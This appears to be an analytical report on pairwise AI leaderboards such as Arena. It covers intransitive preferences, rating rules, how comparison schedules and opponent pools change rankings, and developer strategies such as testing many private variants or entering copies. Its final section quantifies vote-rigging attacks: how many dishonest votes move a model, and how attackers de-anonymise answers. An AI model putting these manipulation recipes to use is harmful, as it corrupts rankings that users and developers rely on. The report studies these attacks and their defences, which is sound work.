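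*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tested whether Arena votes contain cyclic patterns beyond sampling noise. It used 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models to estimate each pair's log odds, which under the Bradley-Terry model equal the difference between the two models' scores. It split the log odds into a part that one score per model can reproduce and a cyclic remainder that no set of scores can. The remainder made up 4.2% of the variation. In 2,000 simulations where the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, the remainder averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of the simulations.

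After correction for noise, the misfit was about 0.0013 bits per comparison, which corresponds to a typical error of two percentage points in a win probability. An error of that size hardly affects predictions, but it equals about 15 rating points, more than most of the leads at the top of Arena.

A cyclic remainder doesn't require a majority cycle. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 55%, the order is clearly A, B, C. There is still a remainder because, under a single-score model, the first two results imply that A should beat C 69% of the time. A positive test result is therefore good evidence against a single score but much weaker evidence that preferences run in circles.

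Preferences show little sign of running in circles among the top models on Arena. Gharat and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat every other model they selected from an early release of votes, even though the data violated stronger transitivity conditions. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) ranked 20 early Arena models by the number of opponents each had beaten. GPT-4 beat all 19 others, and each of the next four beat every model ranked below it.

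Models that allow for cycles also predict votes no better. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) rejected the Bradley-Terry model on 1.5 million Arena votes. Elo still had a slightly lower prediction error (0.6607) than a system that can represent cycles (0.6611) or a separate win rate for each pair (0.6619). With 1.8 million votes, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that flexible models improved predictions by at most 0.02%, and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs that were not in the data used to fit them.

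Cycles appear more often in other settings. When AI judges compared three answers to the same question in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o's verdicts formed a cycle in 4.7% of tests, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. These rates don't distinguish lasting circular preferences from careless verdicts. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated rankings of models by measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as votes, and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subject areas tested. But it searched every combination of three measures and three models, so finding at least one cycle in most subject areas is not surprising.

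### Four definitions of the best system

When no single order fits every pair, "best" can be defined in several ways. The Condorcet winner beats every other system head to head, but may not exist. The Copeland winner beats the most opponents. The Borda winner has the highest average win probability. The von Neumann winner, also called a maximal lottery, assigns each system a probability of being drawn, so that the drawn system wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any opponent. At least one von Neumann winner always exists.

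In this table, each row gives one system's win probabilities.

| System | Against A | Against B | Against C | Opponents beaten | Borda score | Share of the von Neumann mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 45% | 1 | 57.5% | 2/7 |
| B | 30% | – | 60% | 1 | 45.0% | 1/7 |
| C | 55% | 40% | – | 1 | 47.5% | 4/7 |

No system is a Condorcet winner, and all three tie under Copeland's rule. A has the highest Borda score because it beats B so easily, but C has the largest share of the mix. In a three-way cycle, each system's share is proportional to the gap between the other two, and the gap between A and B is the widest.

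A Condorcet winner, if there is one, also wins under the Copeland and von Neumann rules, but it can lose under Borda. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives an example in which A beats both B and C about 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%, so B has the higher Borda score. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair also ranks B first.

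The number of comparisons needed also depends on how the winner is defined. Confirming a Condorcet winner among K systems requires settling only the K − 1 pairs that include it. Confirming a Copeland winner may also require settling pairs among its rivals, because one of them could have beaten more opponents. Confirming a Borda winner requires only a clear lead in average win rate. If C beat A 50.5% of the time in the table above, instead of 55%, it would take about 78,000 comparisons of that pair to show that A is not the Condorcet winner, but only about 400 comparisons, spread evenly over the three pairs, to show that A has a higher Borda score than C. Borda is the definition that requires more comparisons when two systems have nearly equal averages but one clearly beats the other, as in Shah and Wainwright's worst case.

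The von Neumann mix depends on all the win probabilities, but small errors in estimating them weaken it only slightly. If every estimate is within one percentage point of the truth, a mix computed from them still wins at least 49% of the time against any opponent. For three systems, that precision takes about 14,000 comparisons per pair at 95% confidence.

### How the schedule can pick the winner

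Now suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Since a Bradley-Terry fit matches every system's predicted wins to its actual wins, the scores s satisfy, for each system i,

Σⱼ nᵢⱼ × [Pᵢⱼ − σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)] = 0

where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j, Pᵢⱼ is i's share of the wins, and σ(x) is the model's win probability for a lead of x. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that these equations have exactly one solution, apart from adding a constant to every score, as long as the comparisons connect the whole field.

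When each pair is compared equally often, the solution is a three-way tie. Each system wins 60% of its comparisons against one opponent and 40% against the other, the same total as winning 50% against both.

Next, let the site compare A with B r times as often as it compares the other pairs. C's two pairs still have equal counts, so its predicted win probabilities against A and B must add up to 60% + 40% = 100%. That is possible only if C's score lies exactly halfway between theirs. If d is A's lead over B, A's equation becomes

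r × [0.6 − σ(d)] = σ(d/2) − 0.4

At d = 0, the left side is 0.1r and the right side is 0.1. If r is greater than 1, the left side is larger, so d must be positive for the two sides to be equal. A therefore ranks first, C second and B last.

| Comparisons of A with B, for each one of the other pairs | A's lead over C | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 14 points | 28 points |
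| 10 | 30 points | 60 points |
| Without limit | 35 points | 70 points |

The cycle is symmetric, so comparing B with C more often puts B first, A second and C last. Comparing C with A more often puts C first.

Confidence intervals don't show that the winner depends on how often each pair is compared. With 10,000 comparisons of A with B and 1,000 of each other pair, A comes first, nearly four standard errors ahead of C. If the 10,000 comparisons are between B and C instead, B comes first by the same margin. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions makes either winner look more certain.

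Hamilton and colleagues show that this can happen whenever the log odds don't add up along every chain of comparisons. Some two schedules then lead to different final ratings. A cycle isn't necessary, and as Tang and colleagues point out, a skewed schedule can produce the wrong order even when the true one is clear. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, with these win probabilities:

- A beats B 55% of the time, C 60% and D 80%.
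- B beats C 60% of the time and D 80%.
- C beats D 60% of the time.

If a site compares only A with C, C with D, and B with D, the fit puts B 100 points ahead of A, even though A does at least as well as B against every opponent. The data link A and B only through C and D, and B's 80% win rate against D implies a larger lead over D than A gets from the two 60% win rates, A over C and C over D, combined.

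On Arena, the best-documented departure from additive log odds occurs in votes between near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues found that, relative to unrelated pairs, the log odds in votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times what Arena's scores implied. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of a model in one generation and 1.12 for other models from one developer. For example, the scores implied that yi-large-preview had a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of 229 decisive votes. This is likely because near-copies share most of their strengths and quirks, so the few remaining differences decide the vote.

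Correcting for this barely changed the ranking. Models moved by 2.2 points on average, and none moved by more than eight, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. But the finding matters to a developer who wants to know how much a new version improves on the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the new version's win rate against the old one to within three percentage points. Estimates from votes against other opponents were still 2.5 points off, however many votes were used.

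### Giving rare pairs more weight

Weighting each comparison by the inverse of its pair's sampling probability removes the schedule's influence. If A and B meet ten times as often as the other pairs, each of their comparisons counts one-tenth as much. All pairs then have equal weight in the fitting equations, and the three-way cycle becomes a tie again. LMSYS described this method for Chatbot Arena in 2024 to estimate the scores that would result if pairs were chosen uniformly. LMArena's ranking code also includes a reweighting feature.

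The correction makes the scores noisier. With weights w, the comparisons carry as much information as

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

equally weighted ones. In the example with 10,000 comparisons of one pair and 1,000 of each of the others, the weights are 0.1, 1 and 1, so 12,000 comparisons are worth about 4,300. The same precision, averaged over the three pairs, takes 2.8 times as many comparisons as an even schedule would. A pair with only ten votes would be far worse, because each of them would count as much as 1,000 votes on the most common pair.

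If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, weighted and unweighted fits would approach the same scores as the number of comparisons grew, and weighting would only add noise. Weighting is useful because the model is wrong by an unknown amount.

Weighting also can't supply results for pairs that were never compared. In the example with only three of six pairs, those three already have equal counts, so weighting would leave B 100 points ahead of A. Arena has many such missing pairs.

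### Why the pool of opponents still matters

When every pair counts equally, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks systems by Borda score, as Tang and colleagues prove for unlimited data. A system's Borda score is its average win rate against the other systems, so it depends on which systems are included. Adding an exact copy of B to the earlier three-way cycle gives A two opponents that it beats 60% of the time and one that it loses to, while C now loses to two opponents and beats one. Even if every pair gets the same number of comparisons, A rises to first place, 17 points ahead of B and its copy and 35 ahead of C. Because A rises without changing, developers have a reason to care which models are on the list.

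Somebody must therefore choose the target mix of opponents, as well as the mix of prompts. Giving all pairs equal weight is also a choice. On a leaderboard with 427 models, many of them obsolete, equal weighting makes a new model's rank depend partly on how thoroughly it beats systems that hardly anyone still uses. Counting only current models would make more sense for a reader choosing between them.

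Khalaf, Wang and colleagues favour the von Neumann mix in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), partly because adding copies of a model can't distort it. If the cycle includes two copies of B, A and C still get a third each and the copies share the remaining third. On Arena's votes, the mix was entirely Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is possible only if no other model beat it head to head.

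The mix can be very sensitive to who votes, though. In a three-model example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers prefer model 1 to both others 80% of the time, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle in which model 3 beats model 1. If 51% of the votes are in English, model 1 gets the whole mix. At 49%, its share drops to about half and model 3 gets nearly all the rest, because model 1's win probability against model 3 has fallen from 50.6% to 49.4%. It takes about 54,000 comparisons to tell whether a probability that close to 50% is above or below it. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose choosing the mix that does best for whichever group it serves worst. When Arena's votes were divided by language, this method spread the probability over four models.

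### Locally stable leaderboards

A single ranking can fail to reflect the preferences of a large minority of users. In January 2026 Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist at Harvard, posted a proposal to prevent this. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, defines the top k models as "locally stable" if no other model is preferred to all k of them by more than 1/k of users. A ranking is locally stable if this holds for every k.

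The problem appears in an example with six models, a to f, where 60% of users rank them in that order and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Every model beats those after it 60% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry order is a, b, c, d, e, f. But 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which is more than a third, so the top three is not locally stable. Replacing c with f makes it stable.

A second population has the same win probabilities for every pair, but each user's favourite is a, b or c, and the original top three suits everyone. If each user votes only once, no number of votes can distinguish the two populations, so the leaderboard needs several comparisons from the same person.

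Haghtalab and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses those comparisons adaptively. The number of comparisons it needs from each user grows roughly in proportion to k/ε², where ε is the allowed estimation error. For a top ten (k = 10) and an ε of 0.05, k/ε² is 4,000, before multiplying by a constant and a logarithmic factor. Chatbot Arena had received an average of 2.7 votes per user by January 2024.

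The proven guarantee is also weak. For a full ranking, it limits the dissatisfied share to about 64/k instead of 1/k. For a top ten or even a top fifty, 64/k is more than 100%, so the guarantee sets no limit.

The algorithms did much better in simulation. Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 highest-ranked models in a release of Arena votes and created artificial users whose preferences clustered around the rankings for 20 categories of prompt. When the users in each cluster were most alike, the Bradley-Terry ranking failed the stability test for the top four and the top five. With more variety it failed only for the top five, and with the most variety it passed every test. The new rankings always passed. However, the simulation assumes that each user has one fixed order of the models, whereas a real visitor may prefer one model for code and another for letters.

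A locally stable ranking is useful for someone who will try the first few models and keep a favourite. It is misleading as an order of quality, since f is in the top three for the first population even though it loses to every other model 60% of the time. One score per system is still the better choice for a public site with two or three votes per visitor, because it predicts votes about as well as more flexible statistical models and can combine votes from people who never return. Separate rankings for languages and kinds of prompt would reveal many of the minorities that a single score hides, though each ranking would have fewer votes and wider intervals.

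## What can developers gain by influencing which systems are compared, and how often?

A developer can raise a model's place on a pairwise leaderboard by entering many versions of the model, obtaining more comparisons than its rivals, or changing the pool of opponents. None of these requires improving the model or casting false votes. Entering many versions exploits sampling error, so the gain is easy to calculate.

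### Publishing the best of several versions

Suppose a developer tests N equally good private variants, which are unreleased versions that visitors compare without knowing their names. It then publishes only the one with the highest score. After n votes, each score has a standard error of about 347/√n points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the published score is too high by an average of

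e(N) × 347/√n

points, where e(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

| Equal variants tested | Gain at 1,000 votes each | Gain at 3,000 votes each | Gain at 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

If a developer tests ten variants with 3,000 votes each and keeps the one with the highest score, luck alone adds about 10 points to that score. Testing forty more variants adds less than 5 further points, because e(N) grows only with the square root of the logarithm of N.

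Suppose a developer's model is truly 10 points worse than a rival's. If each developer enters one version with 3,000 votes, the weaker model ranks higher in 13% of runs. If the weaker model's developer instead publishes the best of ten equally strong variants, that model ranks higher in 48% of runs.

### A luckier variant or a better one?

Real variants usually differ in quality, so the highest score partly reflects a better system. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ points and the sampling error has a standard deviation of s points, the winner's measured score exceeds the average variant's true score by e(N) × √(τ² + s²). A share τ²/(τ² + s²) of that excess comes from higher quality, and the rest comes from sampling error.

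With ten variants, 3,000 votes each and a τ of 10 points, the winner's score is 18 points above the average. About 13 of those points come from the winner being a better model and 5 come from luck. Luck adds 10 points when the variants are identical, but it adds less here because true differences also help determine which variant wins.

A fresh sample removes the luck but keeps the 13 real points. The errors in new votes are independent of the developer's choice, so a score based only on votes cast after that choice is right on average. If the leaderboard instead pools m new votes with the original n, a share n/(n + m) of the luck remains. Adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones leaves 60% of it, and cutting a 10-point bonus to one point takes about 26,000 new votes.

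### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known complaint about this practice. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and they disclose this in the paper. They collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and identified ten private variants from Google, none from academic labs and 27 from Meta, which released Llama 4 shortly afterwards. Another 16 Meta variants were on the vision leaderboard. The abstract of the conference version attributes the 27 only to "one provider".

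Singh and colleagues call this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It also pointed to rules published in March 2024 (LMSYS, 2024), under which the leaderboard lists only publicly available models. But in the same reply Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants. Developers who read the old rules could therefore have missed an option that others were using heavily.

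The two sides also disagree about how much private testing is worth. A summary in the 2025 preprint reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. These results can't both describe the same simulation, because testing more variants never lowers the expected highest score. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires scores with a standard deviation of 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires 27. Sampling error at 3,000 votes is about 6 points, so each gain must come mostly from assumed differences in quality between variants or from the larger sampling error that comes with far fewer votes.

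Arena raises much the same objection in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, arguing that the result depends entirely on the spread the researchers chose. In its own simulation, Arena found a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The formula above gives 14, or 12 if 30% of votes are ties. Arena calls its 11-point gain minimal, but it is nearly three times the four-point lead at the top of Arena's text leaderboard on 18 November 2026.

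Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, and the scores are indeed no evidence of a real difference. With intervals of about ±21 points, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points in roughly a quarter of runs. This random variation is also why a developer gains by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in only about 3% of runs, so one version was probably better.

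Arena defends private testing as a way to find the variant people like most. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that if this helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is reasonable as long as the public gets the same variant, but in April 2025 the public did not. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version and tightened its rules. New votes would not have fixed this problem, since voters did prefer the customized model.

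### Entering public copies

A developer can also gain from copies of a model that all stay on the leaderboard. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) identify two effects of adding a copy. Its votes give the developer another chance at a high score, and its presence changes every model's opponents, which can help or hurt the developer slightly. They prove that the first effect outweighs the second when there are enough models and enough votes per pair, provided the copied model might win a leaderboard the developer cares about and the developer isn't already sure of winning it.

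In the simplest case, n developers each enter one equally good model, and each has a 1/n chance of first place. If one developer enters k copies of its model, its chance rises to k/(k + n − 1). With ten developers and five copies, its chance is 36% instead of 10%.

Hays and colleagues also simulated votes for Arena's largest leaderboards, treating the scores published on 1 January 2026 as the true ones. Adding one copy of a model raised some models' best rank by seven or more places. The gains were larger on leaderboards with at most 30 votes per pair, such as coding, and for models with many close rivals. The simulation draws new votes for each ranking, so some models would have moved several places even without a copy. The average gain is therefore better evidence than the largest jumps. It was positive on every leaderboard and grew as more copies were added.

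The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models. If a model scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, the leaderboard lowers its score to match. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 scores 1500 and copy 2 scores 1512, both get 1500. If the scores are reversed, copy 1 keeps its 1512. Either way, the developer's best score is copy 1's, so the second copy gives the developer no extra chance at a higher score.

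The method relies on developers knowing which of their models is better. If a developer ranks a weak model above a strong one, the strong one's standing falls, and collecting more votes doesn't correct the error. Hays and colleagues therefore propose a variant that applies the developer's order only where the models' confidence intervals overlap. Developers may also have a reason to misreport. A developer with a good open model and a slightly better closed one might rank the open model higher to protect its chance of placing first among open models.

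### Receiving more comparisons

A model's sampling rate is the share of the leaderboard's comparisons in which it appears. Singh and colleagues found that the highest daily rate was 34% for any Google or OpenAI model, compared with 3.3% for any model from the startup Reka. Every comparison involves two models, so if 60 models were active, uniform sampling would give each a rate of 3.3%.

These peaks probably overstate the usual difference. The researchers had about 5,800 scraped battles from three months, or about 65 a day if spread evenly. A true rate of 20% measured on 65 battles has a standard error of five percentage points. Taking the highest day for any of a company's models favors days when chance raised the measured rate, much as testing many variants favors lucky scores. But chance couldn't produce a tenfold difference if the true rates were equal, and Arena doesn't dispute that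 rates differed. It says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

A higher sampling rate makes a model's score more precise but doesn't raise it on average. This helps a developer whose model really is the best and hurts one whose model needs luck to rank first. A model 10 points behind a rival whose score is well established will appear ahead in 18% of runs if it has 1,000 votes, but in only 0.2% if it has 10,000.

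The larger benefit may be training data. A developer that serves its model through its own API sees every prompt visitors send it and can train on those prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI's received 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) received a combined 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models a combined 8.9%. Arena objected to an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The two open categories add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

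To test how much such data help, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of about 200 rating points on this test. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. The researchers note that ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with Arena's, but that correlation comes from models in general and may not hold for one trained on such prompts. The experiment makes a benefit on Arena plausible but doesn't measure it.

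### Steering an adaptive design

An adaptive design gives developers more influence over the number of comparisons, because the models they enter affect how often each pair is sampled. Under the sampling rule that LMSYS published in 2024, a pair with ten votes is about 30 times as likely to be sampled as an equally noisy pair with 100. A developer can therefore keep getting more comparisons by repeatedly replacing its model with a slightly changed version, since each new version starts with no votes.

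Developers can also draw extra comparisons by submitting near-copies of a system, if the ranking method continues until it has settled the order. Separating two near-copies can take close to a million comparisons, or never end if they are identical. Near-copies near the top can use up votes that would have settled a rival's place, while their developer collects the prompts. A leaderboard can limit the damage by leaving the order of one developer's near-copies unresolved.

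Shin, Lee and Ok (2021), in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*, analyse the incentive to copy options in an ordinary bandit problem where owners profit when their options are chosen. The standard algorithm UCB1 chooses the option with the highest average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. Each copy gets its own bonus and therefore its own trials. Shin and colleagues prove that registering more copies always raises an owner's expected profit, whatever other owners do.

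Their remedy is to choose the owner first, using the average reward across that owner's options plus a single bonus, and only then choose among the options. Extra copies then share one owner's trials and make that owner's best option harder for the algorithm to find. The same idea would work for a leaderboard meant only to identify the best developer. It suits a full ranking less well, because a company with twenty different models would get no more exploration than a company with one.

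### Developers who change what they serve

Developers can also change the quality of the answers they serve. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, study options that want to be chosen as often as possible and can inflate their own rewards up to a total budget B. Their example is a restaurant that offers discounts to win more recommendations. Under an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, an option whose true average reward is Δ below the best is chosen at most about

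max( 3B/Δ, 81σ² ln T/Δ² )

times in T rounds, where σ measures the noise. With rewards of 0 or 1, a gap of 5 percentage points and a million rounds, the second term is about 112,000. The first overtakes it only when B exceeds some 1,900 added wins. The bound is too loose to show what a smaller budget would achieve, but it does show that a fixed budget can't keep a weak option in front forever.

The best strategy against this algorithm is to use the whole budget the first time the option is chosen. An early boost raises the average in every later round, so waiting gains nothing. A developer could do something similar by serving a more expensive version of its model just after launch. If the first 1,000 votes involved a version 50 points stronger than the one used for the next 9,000, the pooled score would be about 5 points too high for the later version.

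The timing argument applies to leaderboards better than the guarantee does, because Feng and colleagues assume that each option can change only its own reward. In a pairwise comparison, one model's win is another's loss, so a developer that inflates its model's results also lowers the scores of opposing models, which may include the best one.

In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) consider options that may keep part of each reward. Suppose one option earns 1 each time it is chosen and another earns 0.8. To win nearly every round, the better one must give the algorithm slightly more than 0.8, leaving itself about 0.2 per round. If both give nothing, the algorithm splits its choices evenly and they keep 0.5 and 0.4 per round on average. Braverman and colleagues prove that options can use this kind of tacit collusion to exploit every algorithm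 with low regret against worst-case rewards.

Developers on a leaderboard could do the equivalent of keeping part of the reward by serving weaker answers to save computing costs. If they all weakened their answers equally, no score would change, because pairwise comparisons measure only differences. But this arrangement would be hard to sustain, because one developer could take first place by serving its best model, and first place is probably worth far more than the savings on computing.

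Braverman and colleagues propose a solution that resembles a second-price auction. The algorithm pays the options to report their true average rewards, picks the best and requires it to hand over the second-best average in every round. If an option falls short once, it is never chosen again. A leaderboard could likewise ask developers to declare what they are entering and remove models that don't match the declaration. However, the auction fails if quality changes over time, which is a problem because hosted models do change.

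### Changing the pool of opponents

A developer can also gain when unrelated models are added to the comparison. When every pair has equal weight, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks models by average win rate, so adding an opponent that one model beats unusually often can move that model past a rival, as in the earlier three-system cycle.

Suppose model A trails model B by half a percentage point in average win rate against 50 opponents. A beats a third model, C, 70% of the time, while B beats C 65% of the time. A's total deficit over the 50 opponents is 25 percentage points, and each copy of C added to the comparison reduces it by 5, so six copies put A ahead. With 400 opponents, it would take 41 copies. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, the stronger of A and B would do better against every opponent, and with enough votes no number of copies could reverse their order.

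Developers can raise a model's rank by influencing which other models are compared, which Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) call strategic nomination in *Leaderboard Hacking*. They tested this on about 100,000 Arena votes for 55 models by adding ten copies of whichever model helped the target model most. Targets typically rose one to seven places, and one rose 15, from 19th to 4th.

A real attack would probably gain less. Fleisig and colleagues gave each copy the same recorded results as the original. The data average only about 70 votes per pair, so the win rate for a single pair has a standard error of around six percentage points. Choosing the most helpful of the other models to copy therefore favours those whose results helped the target by chance. Real copies would get fresh votes, so that advantage would disappear.

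One defence gives less weight to wins by models low in the ranking. In tests, it cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Limiting how many similar models may enter is simpler and doesn't change how the leaderboard scores other models.

The pool of systems being compared can affect ranks even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In the same data, including or excluding one family of models moved other models by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random reproduced some of these shifts but not all.

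Removing models also changes the pool. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or open-source. Some of these models met the published criteria for retirement, so the complaint is mainly about notice and unequal treatment. In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

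### Arena's rules and customers in 2026

Arena has since adopted some of the changes its critics wanted. According to an October 2026 copy of its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena publicly lists all models retired from battles. Once a released model enters testing, its developer can't stop the test or suppress the score. A developer that gets a score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model if it differs. The leaderboard now accepts only "first-party foundation models", which should make it harder to enter copies of another developer's model.

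Developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. The policy sets no maximum number of variants, although Singh and colleagues had asked for a published limit, such as three at a time, and for the scores of all variants. Up to 80% of battles may include an unreleased model. Arena also shares conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models.

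If a model was tested before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes". In its 2025 reply, Arena had set the number at 2,000 and applied the label only when more than ten models were tested in parallel. The new rule covers every privately tested model, but Arena doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough or whether the older votes still count afterwards. Hays and colleagues point out that fresh data remove the selection effect only if the ranking leaves out the votes from private testing. Arena is able to leave out earlier votes. According to its changelog, in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though it gave no reason there.

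Arena's sampling rule has become less specific. In April 2026, its policy mentioned showing new and leading models more often. The October text omits this and refers only to adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

Arena also earns money from the companies it ranks. It sells detailed analyses of model performance to AI developers and other businesses, and its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). By June 2026, this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, up from $30 million in December, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

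None of this is evidence that customers get better scores. Anyone can inspect the ranking code and the votes Arena releases, but they can't tell from either how many private variants a developer tried before choosing the one on the leaderboard. If Arena published that number and each variant's votes, readers could estimate how much of a preliminary score might be luck.

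## How many dishonest votes or prompts does it take to move a system, and what stops them?

Anyone with access to a leaderboard's voting site can try to influence the ranking with dishonest votes. A dishonest vote is one that a person or program casts to move the ranking, regardless of which answer was better. A steady share of dishonest votes creates a fixed bias. If 3% of a model's votes are dishonest and all favour it, its score rises by about 10 points against opponents of similar strength, whether it has a thousand votes or a million.

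Careless votes do less harm because they favour no particular model. In their vote-deletion study described earlier, Huang, Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 10% of the votes with random choices moved two models by up to five places.

### How a vote between two systems lifts a third

Because an evenly weighted Bradley-Terry fit ranks systems by Borda score, a vote can help a system that isn't in the comparison. Suppose A is just behind B. A false vote for C over B lowers B's average win rate and leaves A's unchanged, so A gets closer to B. A false vote for A over C helps just as much, by raising A's average. A false vote for A over B does both, so it helps twice as much. Fleisig and colleagues point out that Borda elections have the same weakness, because supporters of the runner-up can insincerely rank the favourite low.

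With n votes per system and evenly matched opponents, one vote moves a system's score by about 347/n points. If each system has 10,000 votes and B leads A by 10 points, closing the gap takes about 290 false votes that compare A or B with other systems, or 145 that compare A with B directly.

In a simulation reported in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that 20,000 new comparisons lifted the target model five or six places, even when it appeared in none of them.

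An attacker can also promote a model in fewer comparisons by voting on other models. With 129 equally sampled models, a given model appears in only 1.6% of comparisons, so voting against one rival as well roughly doubles the number of comparisons the attacker can use. In a simulation in *InterPol* (2026), moving a model from fifth place to first took 45,800 comparisons when the attacker voted only on that model, and 22,200 when the attacker also voted against the models above it.

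These attacks require knowing which models wrote the answers, but attackers can break Arena's anonymity. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) identified most of the models they tested with over 95% accuracy.

### What simulated attacks achieved

Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers to simulate an attack using 1.67 million stored votes on 129 models. The simulated attacker votes for the target model whenever that model seems to be in the comparison, and otherwise abstains.

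| Move | Dishonest votes | As a share of the model's own votes | Comparisons the attacker goes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 5.2% | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 15.6% | 24,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 0.7% | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 3.5% | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 6.6% | 206,000 |

The vote counts are probably too low because they match the number of comparisons in which the target appeared. The simulation assumes that the attacker also wrongly recognises the target 5% of the time, which would add about 10,000 mistaken votes in the last row.

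Min and colleagues used a similar set of votes and let the attacker vote on every comparison. The table gives the average gain for six models, which started in 92nd place on average.

| New comparisons | Places gained, voting only for the target | Places gained, voting on any pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

In a second set of 22 models, which started between 3rd and 64th place, voting on any pair raised a model by only about two places on average. The abstract's claim that "hundreds of new votes" can improve a ranking therefore applies best to models with many rivals scoring just above them.

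Fleisig and colleagues added as many as 10,000 dishonest votes to the 100,000 from their nomination experiment. Models rose by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. A simpler strategy, voting for the target model when it appeared and for the weaker model otherwise, raised models by up to 15 places. Moving a model two or three places often took less than 2% of the total votes.

The number of dishonest votes needed grew in proportion to the size of the dataset, as one would expect if their effect depends on their share of the total. Two per cent of the votes on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 would be about 185,000. But far fewer can move a new model, because it has few votes of its own. On 18 November the leader had 4,273 votes and was four points ahead, so about 50 false votes against it would have erased the lead. If it appeared in 3% of comparisons, an attacker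 would have had to go through about 1,600 of them to see it 50 times. The lead was well within sampling error, so the attack would have changed which model ranked first without overturning any reliable result.

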